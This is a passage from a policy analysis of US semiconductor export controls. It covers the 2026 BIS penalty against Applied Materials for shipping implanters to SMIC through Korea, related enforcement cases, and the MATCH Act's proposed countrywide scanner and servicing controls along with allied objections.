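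Regulators could also require toolmakers to report what their engineers notice, such as a missing machine, an unfamiliar part or a new track through the cleanroom wall. BIS already imposes a similar duty under its Restricted Fabrication Facility exception. A wider duty would cost the government little, but it would put suppliers in conflict with their customers. Fabs might respond by keeping out the foreign engineers on whom the reports depend.

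The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wanted outsiders to review chip companies' compliance programmes regularly. It found that BIS had reviewed only four such programmes at semiconductor-related companies between the start of the 2022 fiscal year and May 2024. BIS replied that voluntary cooperation works better than a rule, partly because manufacturers and distributors run such different businesses. If outside reviews were extended to toolmakers, a reviewer could compare the addresses where engineers service machines with those on the export licences, without visiting China.

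## Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC and the 2026 penalty

In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252.5 million for supplying SMIC with ion implanters without the required licences. This is the best-documented penalty over equipment sent to a restricted Chinese chipmaker, because the company admitted the conduct and BIS published its findings. Ion implanters, unlike lithography scanners, fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, a step needed for both mature and advanced chips. Applied itself sent the machines to the restricted buyer, so the case does not involve diversion after a lawful sale.

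### The route through South Korea

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion. Most of them needed no licence. The main parts of the ion implanters went directly to China from a factory in Gloucester, Massachusetts.

In spring 2020, expecting new US restrictions on customers such as SMIC, Applied began planning a different route. When SMIC ordered an implanter, Applied would start building it in Gloucester, then send the unfinished modules and remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary. Workers there would finish and test the modules before shipping them to SMIC.

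On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied an is-informed letter requiring a licence to supply SMIC with certain items, including implanters, because of the risk of military use. On 18 December it added SMIC and several subsidiaries to the Entity List, citing SMIC's links to China's military industry. SMIC then needed a licence to receive any item under US jurisdiction.

The day after the letter, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. Applied also asked BIS for licences to ship directly from Gloucester, but feared that SMIC would switch to foreign competitors while BIS was deciding. Applied shipped the first implanter finished in Korea to SMIC in March 2021.

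Of the 56 violations BIS counted, 54 were completed shipments, the last in June 2022, and two were attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022. SMIC was not yet on the Entity List in November 2020, so that attempt was a violation only because of the letter.

BIS's schedule of violations shows where the 54 implanters went.

| SMIC subsidiary | Implanters |
|---|---|
| SMIC North (Beijing) | 29 |
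| SMIC Shenzhen | 10 |
| SMIC South (Shanghai) | 8 |
| SMIC Tianjin | 5 |
| SMIC Beijing | 1 |
| SMIC Shanghai | 1 |

SMIC had told Applied that a lack of implanters was delaying the expansion of SMIC North. The eight implanters sent to SMIC South support McCaul's suspicion that the fab had received American equipment without the required licences. But they came from Applied, not over the wafer bridge, and BIS did not identify the chips made with them.

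### Why the machines were still American

Applied's compliance staff believed the work in Korea turned the implanters into foreign products. They relied on a "substantial transformation" test, which they applied mainly by counting hours of labour. When a shipment passed their checklist, they manually overrode the software that blocked deliveries to SMIC.

BIS rejected this theory. Its reasoning had five steps:

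1. US export rules cover everything physically in the United States, and US-origin items wherever they are.
2. Gloucester began each machine for a SMIC order and sent nearly all the remaining parts to Korea. The Korean workers therefore completed an American machine and did not create a foreign one. Substantial transformation is a customs concept that appears nowhere in the export regulations.
3. The share of US content did not matter, because that test applies only to foreign-made items. In most cases such an item is subject to US rules if more than 25% of it is controlled US content.
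4. Shipping the machines from Korea to China was a reexport, which means sending an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. Because SMIC was on the Entity List, each reexport needed a licence.
5. Applied had no licence, so each shipment was a violation, even though the company had misunderstood the law.

The ruling covers finishing work that uses "little or no foreign-origin parts" shipped from outside the United States. It would not settle whether US jurisdiction extends to a machine that a Korean factory finished using many parts delivered directly from Japan. The law firm ArentFox Schiff therefore thinks the case raises significant questions about goods assembled abroad. The ruling also does little to settle US jurisdiction over ASML's scanners, which are foreign-made from the start.

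The law firm Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) says BIS cited evidence of "active evasion". That is stronger than the order, in which BIS repeatedly calls the company's view a misunderstanding. Applied Materials (2026) also used the word "misunderstanding" when it announced the settlement. The facts are consistent with both views. Applied used the Korean process only for SMIC and kept shipping implanters to all its other customers from Gloucester. But it also applied for more than 100 licences to supply SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022, which suggests that it was not simply ignoring the rules.

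### How BIS reached $252.5 million

For each violation, the maximum civil penalty is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Even the cheapest of the 54 shipments was worth just over $1 million, so doubling the value gave the higher figure every time:

$118,450,150 for the shipments + $7,800,000 for the attempts = $126,250,150

2 × $126,250,150 = $252,500,300

At the fixed amount, 56 violations would have cost Applied at most about $21 million.

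BIS imposed the maximum penalty, which is uncommon. Mitigating factors usually reduce the amount companies pay, often substantially, according to Mondaq. Two other penalties from 2026 show how far below the maximum a penalty can fall. One was against Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs. The other was against Bosch, which had supplied sensors and software to Huawei, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

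| Company | Value of transactions | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value | Company's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% | Cooperated after subpoenas |
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% | Reported itself |
| Bosch | About $72 million | About $36 million | 50% | Reported itself |

Applied paid about four times as much, relative to the value of the goods, as the two companies that reported themselves. Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer interviewed by Kharon, thought BIS was signalling that it would seek high penalties where there was no real mitigation. He added that BIS seemed to believe large companies would not take much notice of small penalties.

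Applied must also audit its own compliance for 2026 and 2027, covering equipment sent to or within China, and give BIS the results. BIS imposed a three-year ban on the company's exports but will keep it suspended if Applied pays the fine and completes the audits on time. The employees and executives responsible have left the company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The settlement does not require Applied to recover or disable the 54 implanters.

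### Where the evidence was

BIS could prove its case without inspecting a Chinese fab by using Applied's own records, including emails, orders, shipping papers and licence applications. Even the quotations about what SMIC wanted came from Applied's internal documents.

Investigators would have much less evidence if a Chinese buyer had moved a machine. If an unlisted fab lawfully bought an implanter and later sold it to SMIC South, the contract, the transport records and the fab's production data would all be in China. Applied's files might reveal the move if SMIC South asked for help installing the machine or ordered parts under its original serial number. If local technicians did the work with parts from stock, those files might contain nothing unusual.

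Cross-fab processing would be even harder to prove from a supplier's records. If a fab changed what it used a tool for without moving it, there might be more evidence, since a fab developing a new process often needs the toolmaker's help with settings. Emails about features too small for a 28 nm chip could be as useful as a photograph of the production line. For an unauthorised upgrade, the best records might belong to whoever sold the parts, who may be beyond the reach of US authorities.

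### A violation inside China

The closest documented case to in-country diversion involves Exyte, whose Shanghai subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to deliver 884 items to SMIC Beijing between March 2021 and March 2022 for the construction of a fab. Most were flowmeters and pressure transmitters, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*. The items were under US jurisdiction but not on the control list, so they needed a licence only because SMIC Beijing was on the Entity List.

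Exyte's subsidiary knew that SMIC Beijing would receive the items but did not realise that US rules applied to a delivery within China. The company discovered and investigated the transfers and reported them to BIS. The case therefore shows that BIS can punish an in-country transfer, but not that it can detect one the parties don't report. It also involved ordinary construction supplies, not a production machine that one fab had passed to another.

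BIS settled with two more of SMIC's suppliers in March and April 2026. Solventum, an American healthcare company, and Coastal PVA Technology each paid more than $1.5 million, according to Kharon. Coastal had sold brushes used in chipmaking to SMIC Beijing and SMIC North, partly through distributors. A senior executive said the company had not known it needed licences.

A settlement in October 2026 is more relevant to servicing. Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, agreed to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). Lambda's customers included Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and SiCarrier. Some of the alleged violations arose because Lambda kept making updates available to an existing customer after BIS had listed that customer. A toolmaker that keeps supplying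 software for a machine it sold lawfully could make the same mistake.

### What other sanctions can reach in China

A wilful violation can bring criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026). Proving that a violation was wilful is harder than proving that a shipment had no licence, and Applied's written legal theory, though wrong, would have helped its defence. The Justice Department closed its investigation without action. It could charge managers at a Chinese fab, but it would struggle to arrest anyone who stayed in China. Peters cited arrests and indictments in Texas and Florida when he told Congress about recent prosecutions for smuggling AI chips.

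BIS can also bring a civil case against a Chinese company. If the company does not answer within 30 days, a judge may accept the charges without a hearing, and BIS may then impose the maximum penalty. BIS would have difficulty collecting it unless the company has assets in a country that will cooperate. BIS named only Applied and its Korean subsidiary in the implanter case, although SMIC's senior leaders had also committed to the Korean plan.

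A denial order, the sanction BIS suspended in Applied's case, bars a company from any dealings in items subject to US rules. It also bars others from supplying the company with such items or using them to service its equipment. BIS issued 29 of these orders in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. An active order would severely damage Applied, which earned about 90% of its revenue abroad when it shipped the implanters. It would also cut off supply to fabs in allied countries, so BIS would have good reason not to use it. An order against SMIC would have much less effect, because SMIC already needs a licence for everything under US jurisdiction. No denial order could stop a Chinese technician from repairing a machine with Chinese parts.

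General Prohibition Ten, the rule that could stop suppliers from servicing Huali's machines, also forbids selling, buying, moving or using an item after a known violation. Applied has admitted the 54 shipments, so it knows about the violations and would presumably need BIS's permission to repair those implanters. BIS did not mention the rule in its order, and it is not publicly known whether BIS has given permission.

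Read literally, the prohibition also covers SMIC's use of the implanters, but BIS has no practical way to stop that. The main effect is to prevent the maker from helping the fab, which would hurt more with a scanner than with most equipment. However, the rule would apply to a diverted Dutch scanner only if someone had broken US rules that covered the machine. A breach of a Dutch licence condition would not be enough.

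### Whether the fine deters

Applied's fine is the second largest BIS has imposed. The largest was the $300 million paid by the disk-drive maker Seagate, according to Supply Chain Dive. In the nine months to July 2026, Applied's gross profit was about half of its revenue. If the implanters earned a similar margin, the 54 shipments produced about $59 million in gross profit, less than a quarter of the fine. A company considering the same scheme would expect to lose money from the shipments alone unless it thought the chance of such a fine was below about 23%.

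The shipments were worth more to Applied if they also protected its other sales to SMIC. Applied estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year in sales, or about $500 million in gross profit at the same margin. If supplying the implanters kept SMIC as a customer for just six more months, it could have earned Applied roughly as much as the fine. This is an upper estimate, because SMIC might have kept buying Applied's other machines anyway.

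BIS presents the fine as part of a much tougher policy. According to Torres Trade Law, BIS head Kessler complained that too many businesses had treated export controls as a cost of doing business. The firm puts total penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. However, these totals depend heavily on a few cases. Of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025, $95 million came from the chip-design software company Cadence. The remaining $13 million was only slightly more than the 2024 civil total of about $10 million. Applied's fine was more than twice the civil total for 2025.

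According to the Lokmat Times, Peters considers the maximum fines too low and compared the fixed amount of about $374,000 with the $1.2 million allowed under arms export law. Raising the fixed amount to $1.2 million would not have increased Applied's penalty, since the alternative limit, twice the value of its shipments, was far higher. The change would matter most for repairs, software updates and small parts, which cost little but can keep a valuable machine running. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* says the government has slowed its training and outreach. That could make suppliers like Exyte and Coastal harder to deter, since a higher fine cannot deter a company that doesn't know it needs a licence.

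The penalty also came late, almost five years after the first shipment and more than three and a half years after the last. During that time SMIC could use the implanters to expand its fabs. The fine fell entirely on the supplier, and the main effect of such a case on a Chinese buyer is that other suppliers become more careful. Fisher-Owens told Kharon that checking on buyers may also become harder, because Beijing has told Chinese businesses to ignore some US sanctions and distributors may be less willing to name their customers.

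## The MATCH Act and the proposal to control tools across the whole country

Most US measures against diversion work only if officials know which fab is a problem, and they often find out after the fab has its machines. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties in Congress introduced in April 2026, would make this knowledge much less important. It would stop sales of immersion scanners to almost every Chinese-owned fab, whatever chips it makes, and press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same rule. It would also restrict the servicing of scanners already in China. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

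### The case for countrywide controls

The argument for the bill has four steps:

1. Fabs in China are interchangeable, in the sense that a scanner bought for one can end up serving another.
2. Nobody outside China can verify what a scanner makes after delivery.
3. Controls on particular fabs will therefore fail, so controls have to cover the whole country.
4. A ban on sales would leave hundreds of scanners in place, so controls also have to reach those machines through servicing.

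The bill's sponsors say it could stop SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC from buying equipment for older fabs and later moving it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). No public account documents a scanner that moved this way. Hua Hong's Fab 6 better supports the idea that equipment bought for older chips can be used for advanced ones, but mainly for scanners, since a 28 nm fab would probably need new etching and deposition machines to make 7 nm chips.

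The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, rejects the second step. He said on 30 November that European export controls are effective and that "there is no leakage", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He may be right that few machines leave Europe without a licence, but European officials have no public means of knowing whose wafers a scanner in Shanghai is printing. *Lithography*, a 2024 ChinaTalk article by an anonymous lithography engineer writing as Lithos Graphien, argued that no Chinese company can run these machines in secret because ASML accounts for every one. Reports of outside engineers working on scanners have since weakened that argument, which addresses relocation but not cross-fab processing or a change of product.

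The premise also describes present practice, which a government could change by making access to production records a condition of every licence. China might refuse, but that would be a reason to deny the licence.

The third step depends on how much leakage a fab-by-fab control can tolerate. If one scanner supports about 3,400 advanced wafers a month, as assumed earlier, making 50,000 a month would take only 15 scanners, or 4% of the 343 that Chinese chipmakers are estimated to have imported. A control that kept 95% of the fleet away from advanced chips could still fail. This is the best argument for countrywide controls, but it also shows that they would block many ordinary sales to prevent a few harmful ones.

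China's share of ASML's immersion scanner sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). A sales ban in 2027 would come after that surge, and Chinese fabs could keep making advanced chips with the scanners they already have.

### How the bill changed

The original House bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). In June its main sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding a milder version to the House defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, so this text shows what the sponsor was willing to accept, not necessarily what the House passed.

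| | House bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | All, "regardless of overlay" | All that print features of 45 nm or less, with no overlay limit |
| Fabs under extra restrictions | Advanced fabs, and any fab that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker has ever owned, controlled or directed | Advanced fabs, Chinese toolmakers' facilities, and those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that US controls already restricted |
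| Transfers inside China | Licence for covered equipment, with a policy of denial | Licence for covered equipment and for any item going to a restricted fab, with a presumption of denial |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs | Exempt from the countrywide controls | Exempt from the countrywide controls |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence only |

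Both versions would end the middle band for scanners. The June text does this by citing the US entry for middle-band machines without its overlay limit. An old NXT:1950i, which no scanner entry covers today, would become controlled.

The April definition of a covered facility is broad. It includes any fab "manufacturing at the direction of" one of the named companies, which would cover a Shenzhen fab that Huawei runs but has no stake in. It also covers companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with one of them. This part of the definition is not limited to China and has no exemption for foreign owners, so read literally, it could cover a European chipmaker's home fab because the chipmaker has a development agreement with Hua Hong. Regulators would presumably read it more narrowly. The June version drops this language and does not name Huawei or Hua Hong.

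The exemption would protect fabs such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, as long as they already exist when the bill becomes law and a foreign company still owns and runs them. If a Chinese company bought an exempt fab, the exemption would end, but the machines would already be installed.

A policy of denial leaves an applicant much less room to persuade BIS than a presumption of denial does. Both House texts expire after five years. Until then, no president could withdraw the US controls alone, which is why ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as making them almost immutable.

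The deadlines matter because Chinese fabs can keep buying tools while the governments negotiate. If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, the April deadline would fall on 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the extension. The June deadline would fall on 17 August, or 16 October with the extension. Chinese companies bought an estimated 89 NXT:1980i scanners in 2025. At that rate, they would receive another 37 in 150 days and 73 in 300 days, unless the Dutch government refused the licences.

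### From the Senate to the defence bill

The Senate version came from the Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) explains that this version had the same 150-day deadline and 90-day extension as the April House bill, and a policy of denying licences for servicing at designated Chinese fabs. Meanwhile, a House amendment dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that this left immersion scanners as the only equipment named for a countrywide ban.

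By mid-July the MATCH Act was in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate defence bill, according to an article reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). In late November the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) wrote in *Lithography War* that the Senate version would still cut off servicing.

Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had approved attaching the MATCH Act to the final defence package, and that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed the day before. People familiar with the matter told her that the bill had changed little, with one concession to toolmakers. Companies such as ASML would apparently need US permission to service restricted tools, rather than being banned from servicing them outright.

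The negotiators were expected to release the package within days. Until they do, it is unclear which deadline survived, whether the text names Huawei and Hua Hong, and how BIS would have to treat applications for servicing. The June version was also unclear about servicing. It required a licence without a presumption of denial, but officials were to certify that they review such applications "under the same standard". This could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or that the US and its allies should apply the same test.

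Congress did not appear to have voted on the final package by 6 December. Members were still arguing about other parts of the defence bill, including military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law if it stays in the package. A senior official from an EU country said the White House had told Brussels "We didn't want it" and that the act was Congress's idea, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

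### Which pathways the bill would close

| Provision | What it would close | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Countrywide ban on new immersion scanners | Buying a scanner for 28 nm chips and later using it for 7 nm chips | The same change at fabs that already have scanners |
| Licence for transfers inside China | Lawful resale of a scanner to a restricted fab | Moves that nobody detects |
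| Restrictions on all of a company's fabs | Supplying the mature fab at the other end of a wafer bridge | Cross-fab processing at a fab with a different owner |
| Controls on components | Lawful exports of better stages, lenses and sensors to China | Parts that are already in China or made there |
| Licence for servicing | The maker's unlicensed help with moving or recalibrating a scanner | Work by local engineers |

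SMIC's connected fabs show the advantage of controlling companies instead of individual buildings. If the law covers every SMIC fab, a supplier no longer has to find out whether a bridge connects two of them or what it carries. The June text would only partly achieve this, because it covers just the SMIC facilities that US controls already restricted in January 2026.

The April version of the MATCH Act would restrict all of Hua Hong's fabs before any of them made an advanced chip. The June version would apply the extra restrictions to a Hua Hong fab only once it was producing advanced chips, which officials would first have to discover. Until then, the fab could still order many of the machines it needed, but not a new immersion scanner.

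The bill would also settle much of the uncertainty about whether US law covers Dutch scanners. It applies US law to a foreign machine that contains any controlled US content, or even a chip that was presumably made with US technology. The June version would also let BIS remove the exemption for allied countries. BIS could also restrict the supply of essential American components, which may be the more effective threat, since ASML makes light sources for its scanners in San Diego.

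Both House texts apply the countrywide controls to equipment "exported from" countries that have not matched US rules, but it is unclear whether this includes past exports. If it does, a scanner delivered to one Chinese fab in 2024 could not be sold to another without a US licence. If it covers only future exports, the rule on transfers would not apply to most machines already in China.

If the Netherlands adopted the controls itself to avoid US action, sales between two Chinese fabs could remain uncontrolled, because Dutch export rules do not cover them. To match the American definition of countrywide controls, the Dutch government would have to regulate transfers inside China or achieve the same effect through licence conditions. It would then be claiming the kind of jurisdiction abroad that it objects to the United States claiming.

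### A scanner without its maker

An immersion scanner can keep running after its maker's engineers leave. Lithos Graphien wrote that these machines can often run for months without maintenance, and much longer before they need a spare part. Without parts, each would eventually become an "idle boat anchor". The scanner would first lose accuracy as its sensors drifted and its stage wore. The fab would then use up its stock of parts, and after that it would have to buy them second-hand or take them from its other scanners.

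Estimates of how fast output would fall are few and imprecise.

| Who made it | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lithos Graphien, 2024 | Months without maintenance, and much longer before a missing part stops the machine |
| IO+, November 2026 | Yields suffer after 12 to 18 months |
| Bernstein analysts, April 2026 | Advanced capacity frozen at its current level, with no rate of decline |
| ASML's chief executive, November 2026 | Machines keep running because other technicians take over |

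The Bernstein estimate, from Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*, assumed the stricter April bill. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* argues that production lines could stop one after another because multipatterning makes scanners work harder and wear faster, but it does not estimate when. None of these accounts includes failure rates or stocks of parts, and ASML has a commercial interest in the answer.

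Advanced chips tolerate less misalignment than older ones, so their yields would fall first as scanners lost accuracy. In the earlier yield example, a rise in total overlay error from 2.6 to 3.2 nm cut the share of chips that passed the strictest limit from 90% to 56%. The same rise would barely affect yields on a 28 nm line.

But advanced production needs only a small part of the fleet. Suppose that nine in ten of China's 343 scanners broke down and the other 34 were available for half the usual time. They could still expose about 57,000 advanced wafers a month:

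34 × 3,375 × 0.5 ≈ 57,000

This assumes that the surviving machines are accurate enough and that Chinese companies could use them all to make advanced chips. They would have a strong incentive to try. A broad servicing cut-off could therefore hurt makers of ordinary chips most, while encouraging the relocation and reuse of parts that the bill is meant to prevent. The transfer rule would make this unlawful under US law, but it would be harder to detect without ASML's engineers in the fabs.

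Requiring a licence for servicing instead of banning it would let BIS avoid some of this damage by allowing repairs at mature fabs and refusing them at SMIC South. However, BIS would then have to know which scanners were making advanced chips, and the case for the bill started from the premise that nobody outside China can verify this. BIS's licensing decisions could also change with trade policy, as the affiliates rule did.

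The sponsors argue for restricting servicing because ASML and Tokyo Electron still help sustain advanced production in China. According to ChinaTalk, American toolmakers cannot service equipment in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, while Dutch and Japanese companies can. Even if a complete cut-off would work slowly, continued servicing helps those fabs keep their yields up now. The disagreement is mainly about whether servicing helps China more in the short term than ASML's withdrawal might help it later.

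### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what ASML can sell. It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to prevent the bill from passing. Five days later, Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

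Members of the Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, which The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes as an unusually coordinated step. They asked Congress to drop "extortionate" extraterritorial provisions against close allies and warned that the law would speed up China's independence in chipmaking, as Handelsblatt's *Chipkonzern* reports. The cabinet sent its own letter. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill very unwise and, given the existing rules, unnecessary. He would not say whether the Netherlands might use ASML's position as leverage, but he did not rule anything out, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. Such a threat would be serious because American chipmakers also depend on ASML's machines, but carrying it out would hurt ASML too.

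The bill gives allies 150 or 240 days to adopt the US policy themselves, and US controls would apply only if they did not. This leaves allies little to negotiate except the wording. The sponsors might reply that the US has waited long enough. ChinaTalk notes that Washington has often tightened its own rules first and given the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, and that Congress now considers this grace period over. Ricketts said no when asked whether he would soften the bill to protect European industry, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. But Japanese companies got the impression from their contacts in Congress that the sponsors might give way on some of the broader provisions.

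### ASML's revenue and Chinese retaliation

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, according to Zhang. Estimates usually put ASML's loss at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in servicing revenue, but up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk, according to IO+. Servicing is only 11 to 17% of that total, so the December concession does little to protect ASML's revenue if the countrywide sales ban remains.

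Moolenaar told the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that ASML would lose the Chinese market anyway, because Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and push the company out. If so, ASML's Chinese revenue would be temporary, but the company could still spend it on research in the meantime. The ban would also hurt fabs that have never made an advanced chip.

Chinese retaliation could affect far more companies. IO+ reports that Beijing is expected to further limit exports of critical raw materials. The MATCH Act could become law while Washington and Beijing are deciding whether to extend their truce over rare earths and the affiliates rule beyond 10 January 2027.

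China also adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Suppose that ASML has a five-year contract to maintain SMIC's scanners and BIS refuses a licence. ASML could then face a penalty in China for stopping work or in the United States for continuing. A licence requirement would postpone this conflict until BIS refused an application, whereas a ban would create it immediately. A Dutch rule might not solve the problem, because Beijing could treat it as a foreign sanction too.

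### China's own immersion scanners

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. In *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, Potkin reported for Reuters on 28 July 2026 that production had already begun, led by the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna, according to one person familiar with the matter. The company was founded in August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and has absorbed teams from the Huawei-linked start-up Yuliangsheng and the older toolmaker SMEE.

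Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to the news outlet The Information, which expected SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT to receive the first ones. The five planned for 2026 are fewer than the 12 that Yuliangsheng had reportedly expected to make by the end of that year. The two companies share an address, so the figures may describe the same programme at different times. Even if Aishengna meets both targets, its 25 machines would equal about 7% of the scanners China has imported from ASML.

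Potkin's source said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's models. JP Morgan analysts similarly said that building a few machines is very different from building ones that run reliably for thousands of wafers. Some forecasters expect China to be able to make the restricted scanners in 2030, which @lithos_graphein rejects as too early. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, forecasts the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm production for 2038. James also notes that Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive film used in immersion lithography, so a domestic scanner would not by itself make a fab independent.

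Beijing was already paying for this work before the MATCH Act was proposed, which weakens Dassen's argument. But the bill could still help Aishengna in a way that subsidies cannot. A fab that can buy an NXT:1980i has little reason to risk its wafers on an unproven scanner, and a toolmaker without customers cannot learn how its machines fail in daily production. If ASML could no longer sell to SMIC and Hua Hong, they would have to help Aishengna make its scanners work.

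### What China could learn from 350 abandoned machines

@lithos_graphein, who describes a 30-year career in lithography, makes the most specific argument against a servicing cut-off. The engineer estimates that China has about 350 immersion scanners in operation, worth over $25 billion. If ASML had to abandon its service contracts, a Chinese toolmaker would be free to maintain the machines and study them part by part. More importantly, it could get access to the data they generate, which ASML uses to find weaknesses and improve its designs, and which even the fabs that own the machines cannot see. The engineer argues that operating experience is what China lacks most, and that the law would give China access to it.

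The engineer therefore thinks Washington's position will improve with time, because Chinese fabs will not give a domestic competitor the orders it needs as long as they can buy some ASML scanners, and the chips they make on existing machines will gradually become obsolete.

The argument has some weaknesses. If the reports about Zeiss lenses and second-hand stages are correct, Chinese companies already seem to be studying and reusing ASML parts, so ASML's presence does not fully prevent this. Owning a scanner would not be enough to get its data either, because someone would have to get around ASML's software, which presumably restricts access. Gilli and colleagues argued that the parts of an EUV machine teach engineers much less than the experience of making them work together. This objection is weaker for immersion machines, which are simpler and which China has by the hundreds, but it still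 applies.

This is also in tension with the 2024 article by Lithos Graphien, who appears to be the same person. If scanners become useless without ASML's parts, they will stop producing data as well as chips. Both predictions can be true only if Chinese engineers learn enough in the months or years before the machines fail, or can make the missing parts themselves. That is possible with 350 machines, since they could strip some for parts to keep others running.

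The sponsors could accept that China would learn something from a cut-off and still support it, if they think reducing China's output of AI chips over the next few years matters more than a competing scanner in the 2030s. The advocacy group FDD Action, which supports the bill, argues that no other part of China's AI supply chain is as easy to control as DUV lithography, according to IO+. @lithos_graphein sees the same control as the reason to keep ASML in the fabs. A limited licensing policy might preserve some of that control by letting ASML maintain scanners at mature fabs while withdrawing from advanced ones. But the scanners ASML stopped maintaining would include those in the fabs most closely linked to Huawei and its toolmakers.
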